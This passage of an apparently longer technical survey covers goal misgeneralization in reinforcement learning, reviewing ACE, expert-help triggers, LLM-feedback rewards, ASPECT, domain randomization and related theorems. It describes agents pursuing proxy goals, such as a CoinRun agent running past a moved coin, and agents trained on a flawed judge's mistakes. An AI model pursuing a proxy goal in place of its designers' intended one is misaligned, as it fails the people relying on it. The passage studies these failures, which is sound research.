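The agent then collected the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 other levels. A second version, which maximized the average of the two functions instead of using the human choice, collected it in 65.42%. The human choice therefore accounted for about half of the first version's improvement over the standard agent.

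The standard agent closed 8% of the gap between a crude right-moving policy and perfect play, the hedging agent closed 22%, and the full method closed 36%. In the level where the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

The comparison favours ACE in one respect, because the ACE agent had just practised on levels with randomly placed coins and the standard agent had not. The 50,000 scored levels were new, but their coins were also randomly placed. A control agent trained for the same 100,000 steps with "reach the right-hand end" as its reward would show how much the practice contributed.

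Hedging also requires the two goals to be compatible. In the maze with a yellow gem and a red line, an agent that gave equal weight to "yellow" and "line" would have no reason to prefer either object.

### How ACE finds the candidates

The 2023 paper calls ACE proprietary and does not explain how the algorithm forms its two hypotheses. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published a version of the method for image and text classifiers in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The paper marks the method "patent pending", and Aligned AI, a company where Armstrong worked, partly funded the work.

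This version trains two classifiers together. Both must give the correct answer on the labelled training data. On unlabelled data from the new setting, training pushes them apart where they already disagree most. For yes-or-no questions, the second part of the training objective is

L = mean over A of [ℓ(0 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(1 | x, θ₂)] + mean over B of [ℓ(1 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(0 | x, θ₂)]

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two classifiers, and ℓ(y | x, θ) is small when classifier θ gives answer y a high probability for example x. A contains the examples for which θ₁ comes closest to answering 0 and θ₂ to answering 1, and B contains those for which they come closest to the reverse. In CoinRun, an image of a coin in the middle of a level would be a good candidate for A or B, because one classifier could count it as rewarding and the other as unrewarding.

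The designer has to set a minimum for how often the two classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues tried 10% and 50%. The 50% setting worked poorly when the true goal and the false cue conflicted less often than that, because it forced the classifiers to disagree about examples where the goal and the cue lead to the same answer.

One test of ACE used photographs in which the kind of bird usually matches the background. On the hardest combination of bird and background, ordinary training reached 51.1% accuracy and ACE reached 70.9%. An openly published method from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2023) reached 67.7%, and the gap between it and ACE is within the variation between runs. Like ACE, it learns several hypotheses, then uses a small amount of extra information, such as a few labelled examples from the new setting, to select one.

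The larger difficulty is that the intended goal may not be among the candidates. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers can learn to disagree about unrelated features. If the new CoinRun levels also had new scenery, for example, the two reward functions might differ in how they score the scenery, and a person would have to choose between two wrong goals. Visual randomization could make such differences less likely, but it would not identify the coin as the goal.

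*Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* reports that increasing the number of hypotheses did not remove the weaknesses of diversification methods in practice. On standard image tests, switching from the best learning algorithm to the second-best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

### Asking an expert for help

Trinh and colleagues let an expert choose some of the agent's actions without changing the agent's goal. The expert, which stood in for a human supervisor, was another agent, trained on CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins. It chose one action per request.

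Five of their triggers used the agent's uncertainty about what to do. Two were the probability of its most likely action and the probability of the action it had chosen, and two more used the raw scores behind those probabilities. The fifth was entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions. The researchers set each threshold at a percentile of the values recorded on ordinary levels. A threshold at the 20th percentile made the agent ask for help in about 20% of time steps, so the designer could choose how often it asked.

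All five triggers raised the agent's score on levels with moved coins, even when it very rarely asked the expert for help, and none was significantly better than the others. The gain depends on how often the agent asks, so Trinh and colleagues report it as a curve. They did not subtract a penalty for the expert's time.

They also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to place the training images close together in an abstract space and treats anything far from the centre as unusual. It worked better than the uncertainty measures when applied to the agent's internal features, but only slightly better when applied to the raw image, possibly because a coin takes up so few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters.

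An agent that asked the expert for help at random times did significantly better than the agents that asked when uncertain, and about as well as those that used the anomaly detector. Its requests were probably spread throughout the level instead of coming mostly at the right-hand wall, so the expert had more chances to steer it towards the coin in time. The benefit therefore came from the expert's knowledge of the goal, and the agents added little by choosing when to ask.

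The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where some of this work took place, answers "mostly yes" to whether asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization, but notes substantial weaknesses in current methods. In principle, agents could time their requests for help much better. When the researchers trained a helper on the moved-coin levels to decide when to call the expert, the combined agents scored higher than the expert alone. But a designer who had those levels could also train the agent itself on them.

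Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid worlds, Procgen games and simulated robot tasks. They charged the agent for help. When the expert acts, the reward for that step is

r = R − α · R̄

where R is the ordinary reward, R̄ is the expert's average reward per action and α is the price of help, between 0 and 1. At α = 1, an agent that hands the whole task to the expert earns about zero on average.

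No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. In ten environments, the researchers found a far better rule for when to ask, but only by training with the expert in the test environment. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the methods were too simple, since most compared a single score with a threshold.

The CoinRun test made the levels harder but did not move the coin, so it measured whether help makes up for a lack of skill more than whether it corrects a wrong goal. This matters because an agent that lacks skill may be uncertain, whereas an agent with a proxy goal can run confidently past the coin. Asking also takes time, and a car approaching a pedestrian cannot wait for an expert's answer as a game can.

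### A language model compares the agent's runs

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (January 2024), Nait El Barj and Sautory used a language model in place of a human judge. They repeated Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment, confining the cheese during training to regions of size 1 to 10 around the upper right corner.

The researchers paused training after 50 million of 75 million steps and gave GPT-4 Turbo text versions of the mazes and the agent's routes. They asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, the answer included the problem that training could not distinguish the cheese from its location. Answers also included other possible problems, and one listed eight, including larger mazes, moving walls and fake cheeses. The researchers acted only on the location of the cheese, which they already knew to be the problem.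 A designer without that knowledge would have had to investigate the whole list.

They next ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere and collected 158 runs, from which they formed 1,800 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo judged which run in each pair was better. It tended to favour whichever run came second, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then trained a reward model 𝓡 to predict these preferences:

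P(run 1 preferred) = exp(Σ𝓡₁) / (exp(Σ𝓡₁) + exp(Σ𝓡₂))

where Σ𝓡₁ and Σ𝓡₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two runs. For the last 25 million steps, the agent returned to its original mazes and learned from this reward model instead of the game's own reward.

The new reward improved test scores for seven of the ten region sizes, most at size 4, and matched the ordinary reward for the other three. Nait El Barj and Sautory attribute the improvement to the reward model's penalty for going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. The game's own reward has no such penalty, since every action that does not reach the cheese earns zero. However, they appear to have trained only one agent per setting, so the random seed may explain some of the differences.

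At size 1, the method did not help. The language model had judged runs with moved cheese, but the agent trained with the new reward only in its original mazes, where the cheese was always in the corner and the two goals still earned the same reward. The researchers could have continued training in the mazes with moved cheese, but they chose to study the case where a designer cannot change the training environment.

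The judge did not have to be good at solving mazes. GPT-4 Turbo solved only 10% of them itself, but it could tell whether a route reached the cheese 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A current model would probably do much better at both, but that would not solve the problem at size 1.

The text versions also marked the cheese with its own number, so the language model did not have to recognise it in an image. Later methods do not need a text version. *GoalLadder* (2025) describes work in which a vision-language model compares images using a written description of the task, and another model learns a reward from its preferences.

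### Redrawing a new object as a familiar one

A designer can also tell the agent its goal in words. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* cites a 2023 work by Starace that used written task descriptions to influence which goal an agent learns. But an agent may ignore the words, as the pretrained robot policies did when they continued the old task after the instruction changed.

Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *ASPECT*, avoid this problem by keeping the policy as it is and changing its input. They trained an agent with PPO in MiniWorld, a simple 3D world, to pick up a blue box and avoid a green ball. In the test, it had to pick up a yellow toy duck. Before each action, the system carries out four steps:

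1. A captioning program describes the view, for example a yellow duck 1.0 units away and 34.3 degrees to the left.
2. A language model receives this caption with a description of the old and new tasks. It rewrites the caption so that the duck becomes a blue box in the same place.
3. An image generator redraws the view to match the new caption, keeping the layout of the original.
4. The old policy chooses an action from the redrawn image.

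The duck looks like a blue box in the redrawn image, so the policy heads for it and picks it up. The researchers trained the generator that does the redrawing on captioned images from the original task. One part of the generator encodes the layout, and training penalizes that part for retaining anything the caption could supply. The generator therefore has to get each object's identity from the caption, which the language model can change.

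Unlike visual randomization, ASPECT turns every appearance, including the scenery, into the one the policy already knows. In the second test below, the floor changed from grass to wood and the walls from concrete to brick, and the language model changed them back. The table shows how many times out of ten the agent picked up the right object, averaged over five training runs.

| Test | Original PPO | PPO after 20,000 more steps | PPO fully retrained | ASPECT |
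|---|---|---|---|---|
| New object | 2.8 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| New object and new surroundings | 3.2 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| New object, with the old target to avoid | 2.8 | 5.6 | 9.8 | 8.4 |

In the last test, the original policy picked up the blue box 8.2 times out of 10, while ASPECT did so only 0.2 times because the language model redescribed the box as a green ball. But the original policy had no information about the new task, so the retrained agents are a more useful comparison. ASPECT did slightly better than an agent with 20,000 steps of practice on the new task and somewhat worse than a fully retrained one.

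ASPECT also worked in a simulation with fragile objects. The agent had learned to lift light circles gently and heavy squares firmly, and the test swapped the weights. The original policy lifted 2.8 objects out of ten and broke 4.6, while ASPECT lifted 9.6 and broke 0.4. The simulator supplied each object's weight, so the agent did not have to judge it from an image.

### When the analogy fails

The method assumes that the new object calls for the same actions as the old one. Palattuparambil and colleagues state this formally. Let u be the layout of the scene, v the identity of an object, and Φ(v) the familiar object that replaces it. For every action a, the rewards must satisfy

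R_new((u, v), a) = R_old((u, Φ(v)), a)

and the action must have matching effects in both worlds. If these conditions hold and the redrawing is perfect, the old policy earns as much on the new task as it did on the old one.

A toy duck meets these conditions because the agent can pick it up like a box, but a full glass may not because the agent would have to carry it level. ASPECT can handle a new hazard only if the agent already avoids something in the way that hazard requires. For example, a car that has only learned to steer around obstacles cannot use an analogy to learn to wait at a blocked road.

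Mistakes by the language model or the generator could also be serious. If the language model describes a hazard as the target, the policy will approach it competently. The generator sometimes distorts objects that are very close to the camera or leaves them out altogether. Palattuparambil and colleagues prove that the loss of return is at most

2 · L · Q · ε / (1 − γ)

where ε is the largest redrawing error, L is how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change with the image, and Q is a limit on the size of the expected return after any action. With γ = 0.99, this is 200 · L · Q · ε, so the guarantee means little unless every redrawn image is almost perfect.

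The captions in the main tests were also better than a robot would probably have, because a program filled in a template with the simulator's record of each object's type and position. Scores were similar with captions from a vision-language model, at 8.4 to 8.6 out of ten, but that model also received the types and positions, and the researchers regenerated or corrected inaccurate captions. These tests therefore provide little evidence of how well the method would work if it had to recognise an unfamiliar object for itself.

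ASPECT also cannot fix an old policy that learned a proxy goal. In MiniWorld, the box started in a random place in each episode, so the policy had to learn to look for it. But if a CoinRun agent had learned to run right, redrawing a new object as a coin would not help, because the agent would run past the coin too.

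## Whether designers can list enough factors to randomize

An agent that asks an expert, or has each new object redrawn as a familiar one, needs outside help for as long as it is in use. Designers would often rather prepare it in advance by randomizing so many factors in training that it later encounters little that is new. No list of factors will be complete, but a list can cover causes the designers never thought of if those causes act through a listed factor. This has worked well for physical disturbances such as a change in friction. New goals and hazards are harder because someone also has to decide what the agent should do about them.

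The argument against relying on such a list has three premises:

1. Randomization varies only factors that someone has named and that the simulator can change.
2. A semantic surprise often involves a factor nobody named.
3. Even when someone names the factor, someone must also specify the right response.

If the premises hold, the designer can't count on an agent to cope with surprises it didn't train on. It may still do so, as the robot trained on chess pieces coped with other objects.

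### How well the premises hold up

A simulator can vary only what its program represents, so the first premise is nearly true by definition. But designers can randomize a factor without listing every cause that affects it. For example, randomizing friction prepares a robot for the effects of grease, dust and damp on friction, even if the engineer never thought of them.

The second premise is true of only some surprises. A coin in the middle of a level, a lava bridge one cell higher and a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk are easy to name. Even a language model could suggest the moved cheese, among other problems, so the designer may find it harder to choose from a long list than to write one.

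These examples are biased, however, because a researcher has to think of a surprise before testing an agent on it. Benchmarks therefore mostly leave out the unanticipated surprises that occur on real roads, such as a vehicle carrying switched-off traffic lights. Good benchmark results are weak evidence that an agent can handle those.

The third premise depends on how the designer specifies the task. CoinRun rewards the agent for touching the coin wherever it lies, so the designer can move the coin without changing the reward. A robot that learns from demonstrations needs a new demonstration whenever the right movement changes. If a simulator adds cyclists to the road but no penalty for hitting them, practice with cyclists will not teach a car to avoid them.

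### The diversity hypothesis

Variety may also have to be of the right kind. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined a network that had played the original CoinRun for about 2 billion time steps. They looked for interpretable features, meaning patterns of activity that respond to something a person can recognise, such as a coin or an enemy. They found these features mainly in the third of the network's five image-processing layers. That layer located objects, whose arrangement the game randomized.

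This led them to the *diversity hypothesis*, that a network tends to form interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training varies enough at that level. If they are right, varied textures alone would not teach a network much about objects, and varied objects alone would not teach it much about goals.

To test the idea, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks with each. Two researchers then judged eight features of each network. The table averages their judgments.

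| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The trend is strong, but the judgements were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75% interpretable. The judges could partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

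Editing the network gave better evidence that the features affected play. When the researchers removed its buzzsaw feature, buzzsaws ended 12.76% of levels instead of 0.37%, while the rate of other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the figure to 32.20%, so the edited network still had another way of detecting them.

Hilton and colleagues also tried adding pixel-level variety, with computer-generated artwork and image noise. They hoped this would improve a technique that generates the image a feature responds to most strongly, but the technique still produced only clouds of colour. They suspect that the network could still play by spotting small configurations of pixels, and suggest judging diversity by what the task requires. This is a reason to doubt that a more varied appearance forces a network to learn what objects are, although the experiment did not test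 new goals.

Later evidence is indirect and weighs somewhat against the hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues also trained on 100,000 levels, but the coin had no significant effect on their critic. The 2020 network did have a coin feature, and its estimated chance of success once rose from 95% to 98% when it misidentified a yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin. Differences in the networks or the versions of the game may explain the discrepancy.

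### A theorem about robust agents

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model records which variables influence which others, so it can be used to predict the effects of forcing one of them to change. The paper claims that an observer could reconstruct this model from the agent's choices, even if the agent doesn't store it in any obvious form.

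A guessing game illustrates the method. A hidden coin lies on the right with probability r, and the agent has to guess the side. With probability p, someone moves the coin to the left, and otherwise it stays where it is. The chance that it is on the right is now

(1 − p) · r

and the best guess changes from right to left when this falls below one half. If an agent that knows p changes its guess at p = 0.375, then r must be 0.8, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The proof applies the same idea to many mixtures of changes until it has recovered every relation that bears on the agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximize. If the agent falls short of the best possible utility by at most δ, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

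The theorem holds for almost all decision tasks that meet these conditions:

- **Broad robustness:** the agent does well under *local interventions* on every variable in the environment, and under random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes one variable by a fixed rule, such as moving an object a set distance.
- **No influence on the environment:** the agent's decision does not alter the variables that determine its utility. This is true of labelling images but not of playing CoinRun, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.
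- **No universal policy:** no single policy is best in every version of the environment.
- **Fixed variables and utility:** the changes neither add variables nor alter what counts as success.

Under the last condition, a moved goal is the kind of change the theorem covers, and Richens and Everitt give moved objects as an example. A new object or hazard may add a variable, which would put it outside the theorem. A replaced goal is also outside the theorem because it changes the utility, but Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model contains enough information to find the best policy for any goal defined over the same variables.

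Robustness to new wallpaper falls far short of the first condition, since it involves only a few variables that do not affect the right action. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes will reveal less complete causal knowledge. The theorem doesn't imply that randomized training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined, as happens when every coin in training lies at the end of the level.

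Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that do act on their environment. The agent pursues sequences of up to n subgoals, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then estimate the probability P of any transition in the environment with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

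With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error in the estimated probability of an event is at most about 0.11 if the true probability is 0.5. If the true probability is 0.01, the error is at most about 0.02, so the estimate could be zero. Richens, Abel and colleagues note that such agents need not learn about improbable transitions, and many hazards are improbable. Their theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything and that the environment's rules never change. A sequel, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses the first assumption.

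### A robot hand in a rubber glove

OpenAI's robot hand coped with several disturbances that were absent from its training. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained the hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). Ordinary software worked out the moves needed to solve the puzzle, and the hand had to carry them out.

Their method, *automatic domain randomization*, draws each simulator setting λᵢ from a range [φᵢᴸ, φᵢᴴ] that begins as a single value. From time to time the program fixes one setting at an end of its range and measures performance there. It widens the range if performance is above an upper threshold and narrows it if performance is below a lower one. The ranges adjust automatically, but people still chose which settings to vary, including friction, gravity, cube size, delays, lighting and camera position. The researchers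 also used random networks to disturb the simulated hand, to stand in for physical effects the simulator left out.

One test on the real robot required a sequence of 43 moves. Over ten trials, a policy trained with randomization ranges set by hand averaged 1.8 successful moves, and one trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 3.8. The best policy, trained for months, averaged 26.8 and completed the sequence in two of ten trials. Randomized appearance was essential for the separate network that located the cube. Without it, the network's error in judging the cube's orientation was 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on the real robot, where randomizing appearance reduced it to 8 degrees.

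Akkaya and colleagues then put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still made several moves in each condition, though they did not count them. In simulation, they disabled a random joint partway through a run and measured the effect. Failures rose sharply, then declined as the policy adjusted. A simple classifier given the contents of the policy's memory could predict with over 80% accuracy whether the cube was larger than average.

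These results count against a strict reading of the first premise. Nobody listed a rubber glove as a factor to randomize, but a glove changes friction and finger shape, and the training had varied both friction and geometry. However, the variation was in dynamics and appearance, and the tests did not change the task, because the right response was always to keep turning the cube.

A person's finger caught in the robot's hand would be a semantic surprise. The control policy receives fingertip positions and an estimate of the cube's state but no camera image, so it could not identify the finger as a person's. Its training reward gave 5 points for each completed move and subtracted 20 for dropping the cube, so randomizing friction more would not teach it to let go.

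### Randomizing the game itself

DeepMind's XLand also randomizes the task. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a 3D world in which a program generates the landscape, the objects and each player's goal. A goal consists of one or more options. Each option is a set of relations, such as near, on, seeing and holding, that must all be true. The player earns 1 point for every time step in which at least one option is satisfied.

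Even a short vocabulary can describe tens of thousands of goals. Four shapes in three colours make 12 kinds of object and 66 pairs of different kinds. Choosing three of those pairs and requiring the objects in each pair to be close together gives 45,760 possible goals, before counting any other relation or landscape.

One agent trained on 700,000 games, none of them Capture the Flag, and could then play a version of it. The agents also did well at Hide and Seek and Tag, and earned some reward in every evaluation task that a human could solve. These tests gave familiar objects new meanings, since a cube that had been just another object became a flag to steal and defend. The results are strong evidence that training on varied goals helps with new ones.

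They are not evidence for visual randomization, though, because the goals varied along with the lighting and colours, and each agent received its current goal as part of its input. An agent trained on one goal in 700,000 differently painted worlds would have had no practice at following different goals. Earning some reward is also a weak test, because an agent can do it by satisfying its goal for a moment.

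The designers still wrote the relations and rules that the tasks were built from. In Capture the Flag, each player has to bring two cubes to a floor of a particular colour, which is a new combination of familiar relations, but a cube that burns whoever holds it would need a new rule in the simulator. How the program chose the tasks also mattered, as it did for ACCEL in the cheese mazes. Agents learned more when the program matched tasks to their progress than when it drew tasks uniformly at random.

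### Generated objects and worlds

Image generators can add things that no simulator designer modelled. Kabir and colleagues describe two earlier methods, GenAug and ROSIE, that edit the images in a robot demonstration but keep the recorded actions. This is safe as long as the edits don't change which movement is correct. If the generator paints a vase in the arm's path, the recorded movement goes through the vase, and the robot learns to do the same.

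Kabir and colleagues avoid this by changing the real scene. After the second robot rearranges the table, the system plans a new path around the obstacles, and the first robot follows it while the cameras record. The images and actions match because they come from the same event. But a person still chose the object, the grip and the destination for each task, so this adds new layouts and clutter rather than new goals.

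Video world models, which generate the next view in response to an agent's actions, can create whole environments. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that practised in worlds generated by one such model, Genie 3. It trained on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and a reward model based on Google's Gemini scored its attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural scenes and included walking to a red mushroom.

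This training varied both the surroundings and the targets, so the improvement can't be credited to appearance alone. The test was only partly new in meaning. A red mushroom was a new target, but the tasks still mainly involved navigating to something named in the instruction.

Language models can generate practice tasks for software agents in a similar way. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates scheduling, coding and email tasks. It varies the details of each situation, rewords requests and combines goals into longer ones, but preserves the underlying workflow. This varies the task, but events that break the workflow would still have to come from another source.

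### Irrelevant text and unfamiliar tasks

One experiment with language-model agents comes close to the comparison that the research on images lacks. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained some copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with irrelevant text and others without it, then tested them on different tasks. The four domains were online shopping (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), household chores (ALFWorld) and laboratory experiments (SciWorld).

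In half of the training runs, the text included added details irrelevant to the goal, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. These are the textual equivalent of visual nuisances. The tests differed from that training in meaning, with different goals and actions. The table gives average success in the domains not used for reinforcement learning. Some models were trained to imitate example runs before the reinforcement learning began.

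| Training domain | Warm-up? | Before training | Ordinary training | With irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | No | 23.5% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| WebShop | No | 19.2% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| Sokoban | No | 30.1% | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| ALFWorld | Yes | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| WebShop | Yes | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| Sokoban | Yes | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

Irrelevant text improved success in every row, by 6% to 33% relative to ordinary training. The paper reports gains of up to 42.5%, but its success rates do not support the highest figures. Success in the training domain hardly changed. This is evidence that practice at ignoring nuisances can help when the task changes.

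However, the averages never rose above their starting point. Training on one domain lowered the model's performance in the others, and the added text reduced that drop. An agent that learns from scratch has no earlier skills to lose, so the result may not apply to the small networks that play CoinRun.

Some of the test domains were also not entirely new. Every model had practised a little on WebShop before the experiment, and the warm-up included ALFWorld and SciWorld. On Sokoban, the only test domain absent from this preparation, the added text raised success in two comparisons and lowered it in the other two.

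Written reasoning often mattered much more than irrelevant text. After training on ALFWorld with the warm-up, the model succeeded at 30.5% of shopping tasks if it reasoned step by step and 1.0% if it did not. Irrelevant text made almost no difference to that score.

### Who decides the right action

Generating a new scene is now fairly easy, but the scene is useful for training only if there is also a way to determine the right response. Methods that edit images reuse the original action, which assumes that the edit doesn't change which action is right. XLand computes the reward from the goal, which works for any goal its vocabulary can express. In both cases the designer has decided in advance what matters in the scene.

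A learned judge, such as the Gemini-based model that scored SIMA 2, can assess situations for which nobody wrote a rule. But the agent is then also trained on the judge's mistakes. Suppose a world model generates a frozen pond whose ice never breaks, and the judge rewards the agent for taking the shortest route, which crosses the pond. The agent would learn to walk across ice. A second judge might also miss the error, because nothing bad happens in the generated video.

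Designers can also write one response for a broad class of hazards. Theodoridis and colleagues trained a driving model to stop before whatever blocked its path, which also helped with animals. A rule like this covers many obstacles nobody listed, but it needs exceptions for a drifting plastic bag, which the car can safely drive over, and for a police officer waving the car forward.
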